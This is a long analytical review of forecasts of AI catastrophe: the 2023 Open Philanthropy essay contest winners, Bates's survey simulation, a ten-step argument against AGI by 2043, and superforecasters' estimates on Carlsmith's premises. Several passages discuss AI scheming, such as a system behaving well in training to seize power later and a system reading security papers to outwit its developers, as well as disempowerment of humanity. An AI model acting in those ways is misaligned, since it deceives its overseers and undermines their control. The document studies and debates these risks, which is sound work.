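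Thorstad, who had asked the Future Fund for judges less worried about AI, asked Open Philanthropy for a broader panel. Jason Schukraft, one of the organisers, replied that he shared the concern about groupthink and that they had considered outside judges. But he said the contest aimed to change Open Philanthropy's thinking, which an outsider would find harder to represent. Another commenter, David Mathers, answered that a funder could instead defer to a more diverse group if it thought that group was more likely to be right.

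### Winning essays against particular steps

The organisers received 135 entries and announced the winners in September. All six winning essays gave reasons to be less worried about AI, but they disputed different steps in the case for catastrophe.

Only one was mainly about when AGI would arrive. In *AGI and the EMH*, which won $50,000, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that long-term interest rates would be much higher if investors expected AGI soon. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what traders know.) People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. A standard formula for the real interest rate covers both cases:

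r = ρ + g/σ

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it. The growth rate of consumption is g, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add about five percentage points to ρ. Actual rates were far below what such rapid growth or extinction risk would imply, so either AGI was not coming soon or the bond market was badly wrong.

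Critics mostly agreed that markets were not expecting AGI. In the discussion under Schukraft (2023), *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Daniel Eth said this was obvious without looking at interest rates, because market analysts never mentioned AGI and AI stocks would otherwise have been much more expensive. Matthew Barnett doubted that expecting AGI would raise interest rates. He argued that investors might save more because they hoped to live longer or feared missing out on enormous returns, which would push rates down. Ted Sanders, whose own entry also dealt with timelines, defended the essay by arguing that people with a lot of money at stake have a strong reason to be right. That makes bond prices some evidence of when AGI will come, but only if those people had thought about it. The evidence is weak if Eth was right that hardly anyone outside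 a few small communities took AGI seriously.

The other $50,000 prize went to Quintin Pope for *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities that its good behaviour does not survive. People who expect one often point to human evolution, since humans went from stone tools to spaceflight very quickly by evolutionary standards. Pope argued that this jump had a cause that AI lacks. For most of evolutionary history, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Once people could pass on a significant amount of knowledge, each generation could build on what the last had learned, and human abilities grew rapidly. AI developers don't lose nearly everything their systems learn with each generation, so they have no similar gain to make by starting to keep it.

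If Pope is right, there is one less argument for the alignment difficulty premise, and developers are more likely to have time to correct mistakes. A commenter called Max H replied that the worry was about systems at human level and above, which can reflect on their own training and deceive people. Max H argued that a fairly small jump might be enough at that level, because a system could spend a few hours reading papers on psychology and computer security and pick up the few insights it needed to outwit its developers. Pope answered that he had considered sudden gains from causes other than ordinary training and thought them manageable. Max H's objection seems right, because rejecting the comparison with evolution does not show that progress near human level will be gradual. But Pope's title claims only that evolution is no evidence for a jump, and Max H did not really dispute that.

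David Wheaton won $37,500 for *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. The essay addresses the possibility that had worried Carlsmith most in his exchange with Garfinkel, that a system might behave well in training only until it can pursue some other goal. Wheaton argued that this is unlikely because the system would have to acquire the wrong goal, care about results long after training, and realise that it is being trained, all before it understands what its developers want. But language models learn a great deal about what people want from their initial training text. Training should therefore be able to give a system the intended goal first, and the system would then have no reason to deceive its developers.

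Carlsmith was much less confident. In *Scheming AIs*, published that November, he put the chance of this kind of deception at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed systems that are sophisticated enough for it. His main reason was that a system with almost any long-term goal could behave well in training to gain power later, so good behaviour would not show which goal it had. A system could also understand its developers' goals without adopting them. Even if Wheaton is right, alignment could still be hard, because a system can cause harm by openly pursuing a badly chosen goal.

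Michael Cohen's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* won $25,000. Cohen argued that a system trained only to imitate people is unlikely to take over the world, because the people it imitates would not do so. If so, developers could build a useful kind of AI that is fairly easy to make safe, which also bears on the alignment difficulty premise. But after training a model on human writing, developers now also reward it for completing tasks, which can teach it strategies that no person showed it. Cohen's argument is therefore more useful as advice about what to build than as a reason to expect things to go well.

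Zach Freitas-Groff won $37,500 for *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which used historical events comparable to the arrival of AGI to set a starting estimate of the risk, rather than singling out a premise. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the results, thought this was very weak evidence even if basically right, but didn't explain why. One problem is that the estimate depends on which events are considered comparable. No technology has wiped out humanity, so the record is reassuring if AGI is one more new technology, but much worse if AGI is more like the arrival of a more capable species. The superforecasters and experts in the persuasion tournament had also been unable to agree on which comparison to use.

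### Bates and the spread of premise values

The sixth winner, Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, accepted Carlsmith's premises but objected to how people multiply their probabilities. Bates thought that a single number for each premise hides how uncertain people are about it, and that this uncertainty makes a low risk more likely than it seems.

Bates, whose background is in health economics, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He left out the timelines premise because the contest assumed AGI, and added a premise that nobody deliberately tells the AI to do something catastrophic. The averages below are geometric means of odds.

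| Premise, given AGI and all earlier premises | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Alignment difficulty | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Disempowerment | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
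| *Product of the averages* | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| *Direct estimate of catastrophe* | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates noticed that the experts differed from the rest mainly about disempowerment. Measured by ratios, this difference explains about three-fifths of the gap in their totals, though Bates thought it explained almost all of it. The experts' total is 1.58 times the total for all respondents, and their value for disempowerment is 1.33 times as high. Small differences on the other premises account for the remaining factor of 1.19.

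He also took the closeness of the last two rows as a sign that people's answers were consistent. But the first of those rows is a product of averages. When Bates instead multiplied each respondent's own six values, in response to a comment on an early version of the essay, the geometric mean of the odds came to about 2.3%, a tenth of what the same people said directly. Soares and Yudkowsky would expect the multiplied figure to be lower than the direct one, but a few respondents with several very low answers could also have caused much of the gap. The ordinary mean of the same products was 17.3%.

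For his main result, Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to explain why nobody has found alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer for each premise at random, multiplied the six answers, and did this 5,000 times. About 38% of the products were below 1% and another 13% or so were between 1% and 3%, so more than half were below the 3% that would have won the Future Fund's largest prize. About 5% of the products were 50% or higher. Bates's headline figure was the geometric mean of the odds, 1.6%. When he used only the experts' answers, or adjusted values from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35% to 40% of the products fell below 3%.

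A smaller example shows why so many of the products are low. Suppose there are only two premises, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 99%, independently of the other. There are four equally likely cases:

| First premise | Second premise | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 99% | 0.99% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.99% |
| 99% | 99% | 98.01% |

The mean of the products is 25%, but the median is about 1%, and the geometric mean of the odds is 2.6%. If one premise has a low probability, the product is low, however high the other probability is. So the risk is below 1% in three cases out of four, although each premise has an average probability of 50%.

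A funder in this position who is deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe needs the mean risk, not the 1% figure. Similarly, a ticket that pays $100 if both premises turn out to be true is worth $25 on average, so buying it for $5 is a good deal, even though the buyer will probably turn out to have had almost no chance of winning.

Several commenters made this objection to Bates's 1.6%, and his own results support it. If 5% of the possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability. The mean of all 5,000 products was about 9.7%, which Stein-Perlman thought should have been the headline figure. That is lower than the Future Fund's 15%, but not below the 7% threshold for a prize.

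Jaime Sevilla disagreed about the mean, saying that the geometric mean of odds had the best record for combining different people's forecasts of complex events and that he saw no clear reason to treat AI differently. He thought Bates's real mistake was to assume that a person's answer to one premise is independent of their answers to the others. Suppose an optimist gives each of six premises 10% and a pessimist gives each of them 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million for the optimist and 94% for the pessimist, with a mean of 47%. If a computer instead picks one of their two answers at random for each premise, the mean product is only 2.6%. Most of the resulting sets mix the two people's answers and so represent a view that neither of them holds.

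The mean was 17.3% when Bates kept each person's answers together and about 9.7% when he mixed them, though missing answers may account for part of the difference. Bates called the method "incredibly brittle" when premises are correlated, but he didn't think the problem was fatal. His headline figure also depended on the most extreme answers, rising from 1.6% to about 7% when he dropped the highest and lowest tenth for each premise at a commenter's suggestion.

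Bates's advice to funders is better supported than his headline claim. He wanted them to spend more on finding out whether the world is low-risk or high-risk. In the two-premise example, learning that the first premise is 99% likely would raise the estimated risk from 25% to 49.5%, and learning that it is 1% likely would lower it to 0.5%. A funder would want to know this before deciding what else to pay for. In his survey, the disempowerment premise looked the most useful to study, because low answers to it were common in the safest simulated worlds and rare in the most dangerous ones. However, the survey measured how much people disagree, which doesn't show that research could settle the question.

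### Ten steps to AGI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), one of the best-known entries that did not win, used a longer chain of premises than Carlsmith's and applied it only to the arrival of AGI. It listed ten things that would have to happen for AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI and had placed 15th out of about 10,000 people in a technology forecasting tournament.

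| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms for it | 60% | 60% |
| They invent a way for it to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| They invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| They massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
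| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number. The probabilities need a geometric mean of 79% for the product to reach 10%, and 93% for it to reach 50%. The two thought they had avoided the errors that people usually find in such chains, which are leaving out alternative routes and failing to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had happened. They had described the steps in general terms that did not depend on any particular kind of AI. They had also adjusted their later estimates to fit a world on its way to AGI, where they expected people to build chip factories and power plants much faster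 than today, but also expected a higher risk of war and engineered pandemics.

In the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, one commenter called the case "very unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it required too many things to be true at once. Great success at one step can make up for failure at another. For example, if someone finds algorithms far more efficient than the brain, AGI might not need a massive expansion of chip production. The commenter compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring every one of them to be above average, which gives 1 in 32 instead of the correct one-half.

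Sanders replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, which for some steps are much higher than the unconditional ones. This answers the objection that they treated the steps as independent, but not the objection that some steps may be unnecessary. Even with conditional probabilities, the calculation counts a world with AGI but few new chip factories as a failure to reach AGI.

The last five steps have a different problem. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe each probability as conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded by 2043. But if people have already invented AGI, made it cheap, built the robots and expanded chip production, then no war has prevented any of this, and there seems to be little left for a war to derail. The numbers make more sense if the first five are conditional on no derailment, in which case multiplying all ten is legitimate. If the probabilities are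 instead conditional in the way Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe, most of the last five discounts should disappear, and the total would rise from 0.4% to about 1.1%, which is still very low but no longer below 1%.

The third step lowers the total the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this step would require software and hardware that together beat the cost-efficiency of current computing, the efficiency of the human brain, or both, by a factor of at least 100,000. They based much of this on their estimate of how much computing the brain does. The commenter pointed out that AI systems could already match people at many visual tasks with far less computing than that estimate seemed to imply.

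As of late 2026, the commenter's argument looks much stronger, at least for work done on a computer. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and companies could not use them so widely if an hour's worth of such work cost even thousands of dollars. The probability of the first step also looks higher than 60%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had accepted that progress could speed up greatly once AI did AI research more cheaply than people, and something like this has begun. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research.

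The paper's argument is stronger for physical work. Sanders had argued that a system can play millions of games of Go against itself overnight because a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Companies developing self-driving cars, by contrast, had to pay for fleets of real cars and human supervisors. He found it hard to imagine an AI learning to be the world's best swimming instructor by trial and error on children. Fast progress in software and mathematics does not show whether AI will learn such jobs quickly. The commenter had expected AI to overcome the difficulty of learning physical work by automating research first, then using that research to automate physical labour.

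Even someone who now considers the first three steps certain would get only 10% from the other seven, so progress since 2023 is not enough to bring the chain's answer close to the panel's highest estimate of 45%. A reader who finds 10% too low has to dispute the later steps or the structure of the chain. One common objection was that AGI would speed up the building of chip factories and power plants. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that a system can't help build the computers needed to train it. Less capable predecessors could help, but the two did not expect this to cause an explosion in physical construction.

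Sanders also argued for long timelines from AI companies' spending. He estimated that a 10% chance of capturing 10% of the value from doubling the world economy for ten years would be worth about $10 trillion. The leading companies' investment and hiring in 2023 were far smaller than that would justify, which suggested that insiders thought AGI was far off. By the same calculation, a 1% chance would be worth about $1 trillion. In November 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments. Much of that will pay for serving ordinary customers, so it isn't purely a bet on AGI. But AI companies' spending is no longer good evidence that insiders think AGI is decades away.

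### How far the judges moved

Open Philanthropy gave its largest award, $75,000, to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The report came from outside the contest, and Schukraft called it the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

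Chris Leong asked whether Open Philanthropy was now less worried about AI, given which essays had won. Schukraft replied that the organisation had no single view and that, even for the employees who had judged the contest, he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the judges, because the contest was meant to find the best challenges to what Open Philanthropy believed. He had also written in the announcement that the judges liked some entries for arguing clearly for conclusions the judges rejected.

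Another commenter, Shay Ben Moshe, then asked whether any essay had changed a judge's estimate, and how. He thought it would be just as useful to know if none had. Nobody answered in that discussion, and Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published any probabilities from after the judging to compare with the ranges it gave at the start. It also did not publish the judges' estimates for separate premises, before or after. Wheaton could, for example, have persuaded a judge that deception was unlikely without changing the judge's total, if the judge thought alignment would be difficult anyway.

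Zvi Mowshowitz, who had written a rebuttal of the essay on interest rates, complained that readers could not tell which arguments the judges had found useful and which they had rejected. He feared that most of the entrants' and judges' work would be wasted. He had not thought of entering his rebuttal in the contest, and regretted that after the essay won.

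## Good Judgment's superforecasters on the six premises, 2023

In October 2023, a month after Open Philanthropy announced its winning essays, Carlsmith published a more direct test of his argument. Good Judgment had asked superforecasters to review his report and fill in almost the same survey that the invited reviewers had completed. Because the two groups shared questions, their answers are easier to compare than those from any earlier pair of exercises.

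The Future Fund started the project in 2022, when it was also arranging for Good Judgment to choose the jury for its prize. After FTX collapsed, Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, took over with a contract of $231,000, slightly more than it offered in prizes for its essay contest. The contract covered an outside check on Carlsmith's numbers, as well as forecasts of when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause extinction or permanently curtail humanity's potential.

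In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, each answered the questions alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers, and where others who had not written reviews added forecasts. In May 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round. The headline figures are the medians of everyone's latest forecasts as of that round.

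The table sets these medians beside Carlsmith's values and the medians of the invited reviewers' answers.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Invited reviewers | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 70% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 65% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 30% | 25% |
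| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 76.5% | 40% |
| *Product of the values above* | 5.1% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| *Overall probability given* | 5% | just under 3% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters' final probabilities were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three premises and much lower for the last three. Before any discussion, they were within five percentage points of the invited reviewers on timelines and incentives, but the reviewers' median was about twice theirs for high-impact failures and nearly four times theirs for disempowerment.

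### Disempowerment and the size of the gap

The product of Carlsmith's values is 24.6 times the product of the panel's final medians. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to give each premise a share of that gap. For disempowerment, Carlsmith's 40% is eight times the panel's 5%, and the share is:

ln 8 ÷ ln 24.6 = 2.08 ÷ 3.20 = 65%

| Premise | Carlsmith's value divided by the panel's | Share of the net gap |
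|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 0.81 | −6% |
| Incentives | 0.89 | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.69 | −12% |
| High-impact failures | 2.6 | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 8 | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 2.4 | 27% |
| *All six* | 24.6 | 100% |

The first three shares are negative because the panel gave those premises higher values than Carlsmith did, which narrows the gap. For the last three premises alone, the product of his values is 49 times the product of the panel's.

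If the superforecasters had accepted Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment and changed nothing else, the product of their six estimates would have been 1.7%, about a third of his. Accepting his estimate for any other single premise would have left a larger gap. Disempowerment still accounts for most of the gap (62%) when the September 2022 medians replace those from the final round, although Carlsmith's product is then only about six times the superforecasters'.

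The panel and Carlsmith nearly agree through the fourth premise. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* notes that the panel's medians imply a chance of about 10% that misaligned, power-seeking systems do at least a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Carlsmith's values imply 13.5%. Compared with Carlsmith, the panel thought the first three premises were twice as likely to hold together, but that serious failures were much less likely to follow. If such failures did occur, Carlsmith put the chance that humanity would permanently lose control at 40%, and the panel put it at 5%.

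The panel's 5% contradicts Soares, who thought that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. But part of the factor of eight may come from people picturing different kinds of damage. Garfinkel had complained that damage on this scale could take very different forms. A forecaster who imagines a trading system crashing the markets will give disempowerment a low probability, while one who imagines copies of an AI system spreading beyond anyone's control will give it a high one. Because the premise does not describe the failure, the two could disagree by a factor of eight even if they agreed on the probability for each kind of accident.

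### Why hard alignment did not mean likely disaster

The panel gave a higher probability than Carlsmith did to alignment being difficult, but a lower one to high-impact failures. One of the AI experts put alignment difficulty at 100% and high-impact failures at 0.001%, while another superforecaster put both at 100%.

The first of these two was extreme, but across the panel, superforecasters who gave alignment difficulty a higher probability tended to give high-impact failures a lower one. The median for high-impact failures was 20% among the seven who gave alignment difficulty 60% or more, 35% among the nine who gave it between 37.5% and 50%, and 55% among the four who gave it 20% or less.

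This can be a coherent view. Someone who thinks safe systems are very hard to build may also expect developers to discover this early and become careful about what they deploy. The anonymous software engineer among the invited reviewers held roughly this view, expecting warning signs and feedback from smaller problems to lead people to correct the systems in time.

The numbers also fit a less flattering explanation, which is that many of the superforecasters started out feeling that the whole story was improbable and put most of their doubt on the first premise where it seemed reasonable. Those who had already assigned a low probability to alignment being difficult then had less need to assign a low one to the next premise.

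Similar beliefs about people's ability to respond could explain the low estimates for disempowerment. Aschenbrenner, whose own estimate was 20%, thought people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily unless AI improved extremely fast or many systems worked together to deceive their users for a long time. He expected computer security, control over computing hardware, help from other AI systems and competition between many powerful actors to keep any one system in check. In the persuasion tournament, many sceptics also expected people to notice the danger and regulate AI.

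The sceptics' other main argument there, that the last few thousand survivors would be very hard to reach, doesn't apply to this premise. Humanity can permanently lose control without anyone dying, so a forecaster who relied on that argument should have given disempowerment a much higher probability than extinction.

The higher values for the first three premises are easier to understand. The median forecast was an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070, which is almost half a century away. The release of two impressive language models between the first and last rounds probably helped raise that median from 67.5%. Anyone who expects such systems to be possible will also easily believe that companies and governments will want them, and 17 of the 21 superforecasters gave the incentives premise at least 60% from the start.

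On the last premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, nine of the 21 panelists gave a probability of at least 95% and eight gave 20% or less. Because the answers were so divided, the median would have fallen from 76.5% to 35% if just three people had moved from the high group to the low one. The fall to 40% by May 2023 might therefore reflect a few changes of mind, or a few newcomers, rather than a general shift.

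Giving this premise a lower probability reduces the product of all six, even if a forecaster expects AI systems to be just as powerful and humans just as likely to lose control of them. Aschenbrenner gave it 50% because he thought the systems' values would probably be only subtly wrong, and might even be better than people's. Tarsney gave it 80%, and thought it plausible that in some of these futures humans should have handed over power anyway.

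### Superforecasters with AI expertise

In September 2022, the ten superforecasters whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts gave quite different answers from the other eleven. The table shows each group's median answers.

| Premise | AI experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 60% |
| Incentives | 89.5% | 82% |
| Alignment difficulty | 65% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 13.5% | 40% |
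| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| *Overall probability given* | 0.15% | 0.35% |

(The overall figure for the others covers the eight who gave a plain number.)

The ten experts showed the same pattern as the final panel, but more strongly, with higher values for the first three premises and lower ones for failures and catastrophe. Their overall median was less than half that of the other superforecasters. In the persuasion tournament, by contrast, AI experts who were not superforecasters had been several times more worried than the superforecasters. This suggests that knowledge of AI is not enough by itself to make people expect a catastrophe.

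The experts were also more divided. They gave the three lowest overall probabilities, including one of 0%, and the highest, 15%, so their median is a poor summary of their views.

Most of the difference between the two groups' totals comes from the last premise. Multiplying each person's own values for the first five premises gives a median chance of disempowerment of about 0.1% for the experts and 0.3% for the others. Including the sixth premise lowers the experts' figure to about 0.02% and barely changes the others'. The experts' low totals therefore depend heavily on their opinion of a world run by AI systems, and knowing about AI doesn't obviously make them authorities on that subject.

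The samples are also small. Six of the ten experts gave the last premise a probability of 20% or less, compared with two of the eleven others. If expertise made no difference, a split at least this lopsided would occur about one time in sixteen. With six premises to compare, one such split would not be surprising.

### Direct answers and multiplied ones

Good Judgment added one question, about the multiple-stage fallacy, to the reviewers' survey. It asked forecasters whether multiplying their probabilities for the premises gave a significantly different result from the one they would have given directly, and in which direction.

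Of the 18 superforecasters who gave a plain number for the whole argument, 13 gave one that matches the product of their six premise values, allowing for rounding. Most of the others gave a number higher than their product. One gave 5% when the product was 2.8%, another 15% when it was 0.4%, and a third 5% when it was 0.007%. Only one gave a clearly lower number, 12% when the product was 16%. Another superforecaster answered "20% or around 0%", with premise values that multiply to about two in a million.

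The third of those forecasters gave 7% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment, 6% for catastrophe and 5% overall. These look like estimates of whether each event will happen at all, without assuming the steps before it. If so, the 5% overall makes sense, and the mistake was in the premise values. The forecaster who gave 15% overall showed a similar pattern, with 40%, 15% and 10% for the last three premises. If both misread the questions this way, they made one of the errors Yudkowsky had warned about, even though every question included the condition.

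The superforecasters were less prone to another of those errors, a reluctance to use extreme values. About a third of their premise values were either 5% or lower or 95% or higher. But nearly half of the values in the high group were for the last premise, and nobody went above 70% for disempowerment. Yudkowsky and Soares were worried about people who give less than 95% when they should give 95%, and people who are willing to give 1% can still make that mistake.

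The medians are weaker evidence for Soares than they first appear. In May 2023 the panel's overall figure was 1%, five times the product of its premise medians, but in September 2022 the overall figure was 0.3% and the product was 0.9%. The September product was higher because people doubted different premises, and many gave the premise they doubted most a probability below the panel's median for it. When each person's answers from that month are multiplied separately, the median product is only about 0.1%.

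Discussion and updating more than tripled the Good Judgment panel's overall probability, which cut the gap with Carlsmith's 5% from about 17-fold to fivefold. But the product of the panel's premise medians fell to less than a quarter of its earlier value, so by that measure the gap grew from sixfold to 25-fold.

The total may be higher because the platform listed the overall question separately, so more people may have answered it directly. If they did, Soares would have predicted the higher total. But new forecasters had also joined, and everyone had seen eight more months of AI progress. Separating these causes would require each person's final answers, which are not available.

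### Forecasts of AGI and of catastrophe by 2200

The panel also forecast the three propositions in the Future Fund's prize, plus the chance of AGI by 2070. It put the chance of AGI at 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. If AGI is developed by 2070, the panel estimated a 6% chance that loss of control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200.

If Beckstead had adopted the panel's 6%, his estimate would have fallen far enough for a $500,000 prize. The panel's 12% for 2043 would have narrowly missed the threshold, and its figure for 2100 matched his. The 6% is also near the bottom of the Open Philanthropy contest judges' starting range.

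These answers are hard to reconcile with those on the six premises. The panel gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070, twice its figure for AGI. For both medians to make sense, about half of the futures with APS systems by 2070 would have to be ones without AGI. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* notes that the two answers are technically compatible because the thresholds differ, but leaves open whether the difference justifies so large a gap. A system that could run a military campaign or a research programme but could not replace a plumber, for example, might count as an APS system but not as AGI.

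Superforecasters' answers about AGI seem to depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the persuasion tournament, their median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2060. Yet according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters surveyed after the tournament gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, on a definition close to the Future Fund's. Good Judgment's panel gave a 40% chance by 2070. Differences in membership and AI progress in early 2023 may explain some of the gap, but a threefold disagreement between two groups of superforecasters is a reason not to rely too heavily on either number.

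The 6% can be consistent with the panel's 1% for the whole argument. If all of the 1% falls in futures where AGI exists by 2070, which have a 40% chance, then the risk by 2070 within those futures is 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%. That leaves 3.5 of the 6 percentage points for the following 130 years. If we use the product of 0.2% instead of the 1%, the risk by 2070 is 0.5%, which leaves 5.5 points for later. Either way, the panel must have thought that most of the danger from AGI lay after 2070, when Carlsmith's argument stops.

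If AGI arrives in 2065, it has only five years to ruin humanity's future before a 2070 deadline. Superforecasters in the persuasion tournament likewise tripled their estimate of extinction given AGI by 2070 when the deadline for extinction moved from 2100 to 2200. A 2070 deadline therefore makes superforecasters appear less worried about AI than they are. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to catastrophe by 2200, which excludes any risk from AGI that arrives later.

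### Why Carlsmith moved only slightly

By the time the panel finished, Carlsmith's own estimate was above 10%. He wrote that he had lowered his confidence somewhat in response to the panel, the persuasion tournament and other outside evidence, but had not moved heavily towards the superforecasters' views.

The superforecasters' written arguments had not changed his mind much, and without persuasive arguments he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people who had considered AI risk thought it was lower than he did, so he was not very surprised that another such group did too.

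He accepted that he had to move at least a little. If high estimates from the panel would have made him more worried, low ones must make him less so, because the average of the opinions he might end up with has to equal the opinion he starts with. How far he should move depends on what he expected. Take someone who puts the risk at 10% and would go to 14% if a panel agreed with them or gave a higher figure. If they thought there was an even chance of that, a lower figure from the panel should bring them down to 6%:

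0.5 × 14% + 0.5 × 6% = 10%

If they had already thought it 80% likely that the panel would come in lower, they should go down only to 9%:

0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 9% = 10%

(These numbers are invented.) Carlsmith had not written down a forecast beforehand, but thought he would have considered a lower figure more likely. This is a fair defence of a small change, though it relies on his memory of what he would have expected.

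He had a separate reason for resisting the panel's 40% on the last premise, which he regarded as substantially a question of philosophy and ethics. A record of predicting elections and wars is no evidence of good judgement about whether a future run by AI systems would be a tragedy. He is right, but the last premise accounts for only a small part of the disagreement. The product of his probabilities for the first five premises is 5.4% and the panel's is 0.5%, still a tenfold gap. If he took the panel's medians for those five and kept his own 95% for the sixth, he would get about 0.5%.

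Carlsmith gave one of the better arguments for deferring more to the forecasters. He thought the difficulty lies more in weighing the considerations than in identifying them. Successful forecasters may have their greatest advantage in this weighing, a skill that written reviews show badly. A forecaster can be right to give disempowerment 5% without being able to explain why it isn't 20%. If so, finding the reviews unpersuasive was a weaker reason to discount the numbers than it may have seemed. He saw a similar problem with markets and academic economists, who also seemed to give explosive growth from AI a much lower probability than he did.

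Commenting on *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, David Mathers thought the results deserved far more attention than they were getting. The large organisations in effective altruism believed that reducing AI risk was the best single use of their money, and the results were a check on that belief from people mostly outside the movement, though he allowed that some of the superforecasters might belong to it. Such outside checks are rare, and a funder that commissions one and then hardly changes its view should have a good explanation of what result would have changed it.

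Carlsmith also credited the superforecasters with engaging with the arguments in some depth before reaching their low numbers. A participant in the persuasion tournament disputed that this had happened there, saying that their own group had hardly argued at all. The complaint applies less to Good Judgment's project, where each of the 21 reviewers had to comment on a long report premise by premise.

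Anyone who does want to defer to the superforecasters still has to decide which number to use. Of the 18 who gave a plain overall figure in September 2022, five gave at least 5%, which was Carlsmith's original estimate. The mean of the 18 was 2.6%, about nine times their median. A funder deciding what to spend has reason to look at the mean, for the same reason as in Bates's simulation, and the mean is about half of Carlsmith's estimate.

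Superforecasters have since come to expect more from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports repeated surveys of the same people. At first, the superforecasters' most common forecast was that AI would be the "technology of the decade". By the eighth survey it was "the technology of the century", which 43% of them thought the most likely outcome. This is a reason to raise the panel's probabilities for the timelines and incentives premises, but these were already 80% and 90%, and raising both to 100% would increase the product of all six only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

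## The adversarial collaboration and the search for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, as Good Judgment's panel was finishing its forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Its earlier persuasion tournament had changed few minds, and it wanted to know why. The participants worked together to identify the sources of their disagreement and the evidence that might reduce it, a method known as adversarial collaboration. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

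The 11 sceptics had all given AI extinction by 2100 less than a 1% chance in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts, one of them Ted Sanders, who co-wrote the ten-step argument against AGI by 2043. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of them. Because the institute chose people for their disagreement, their forecasts don't represent the views of superforecasters or AI experts in general.

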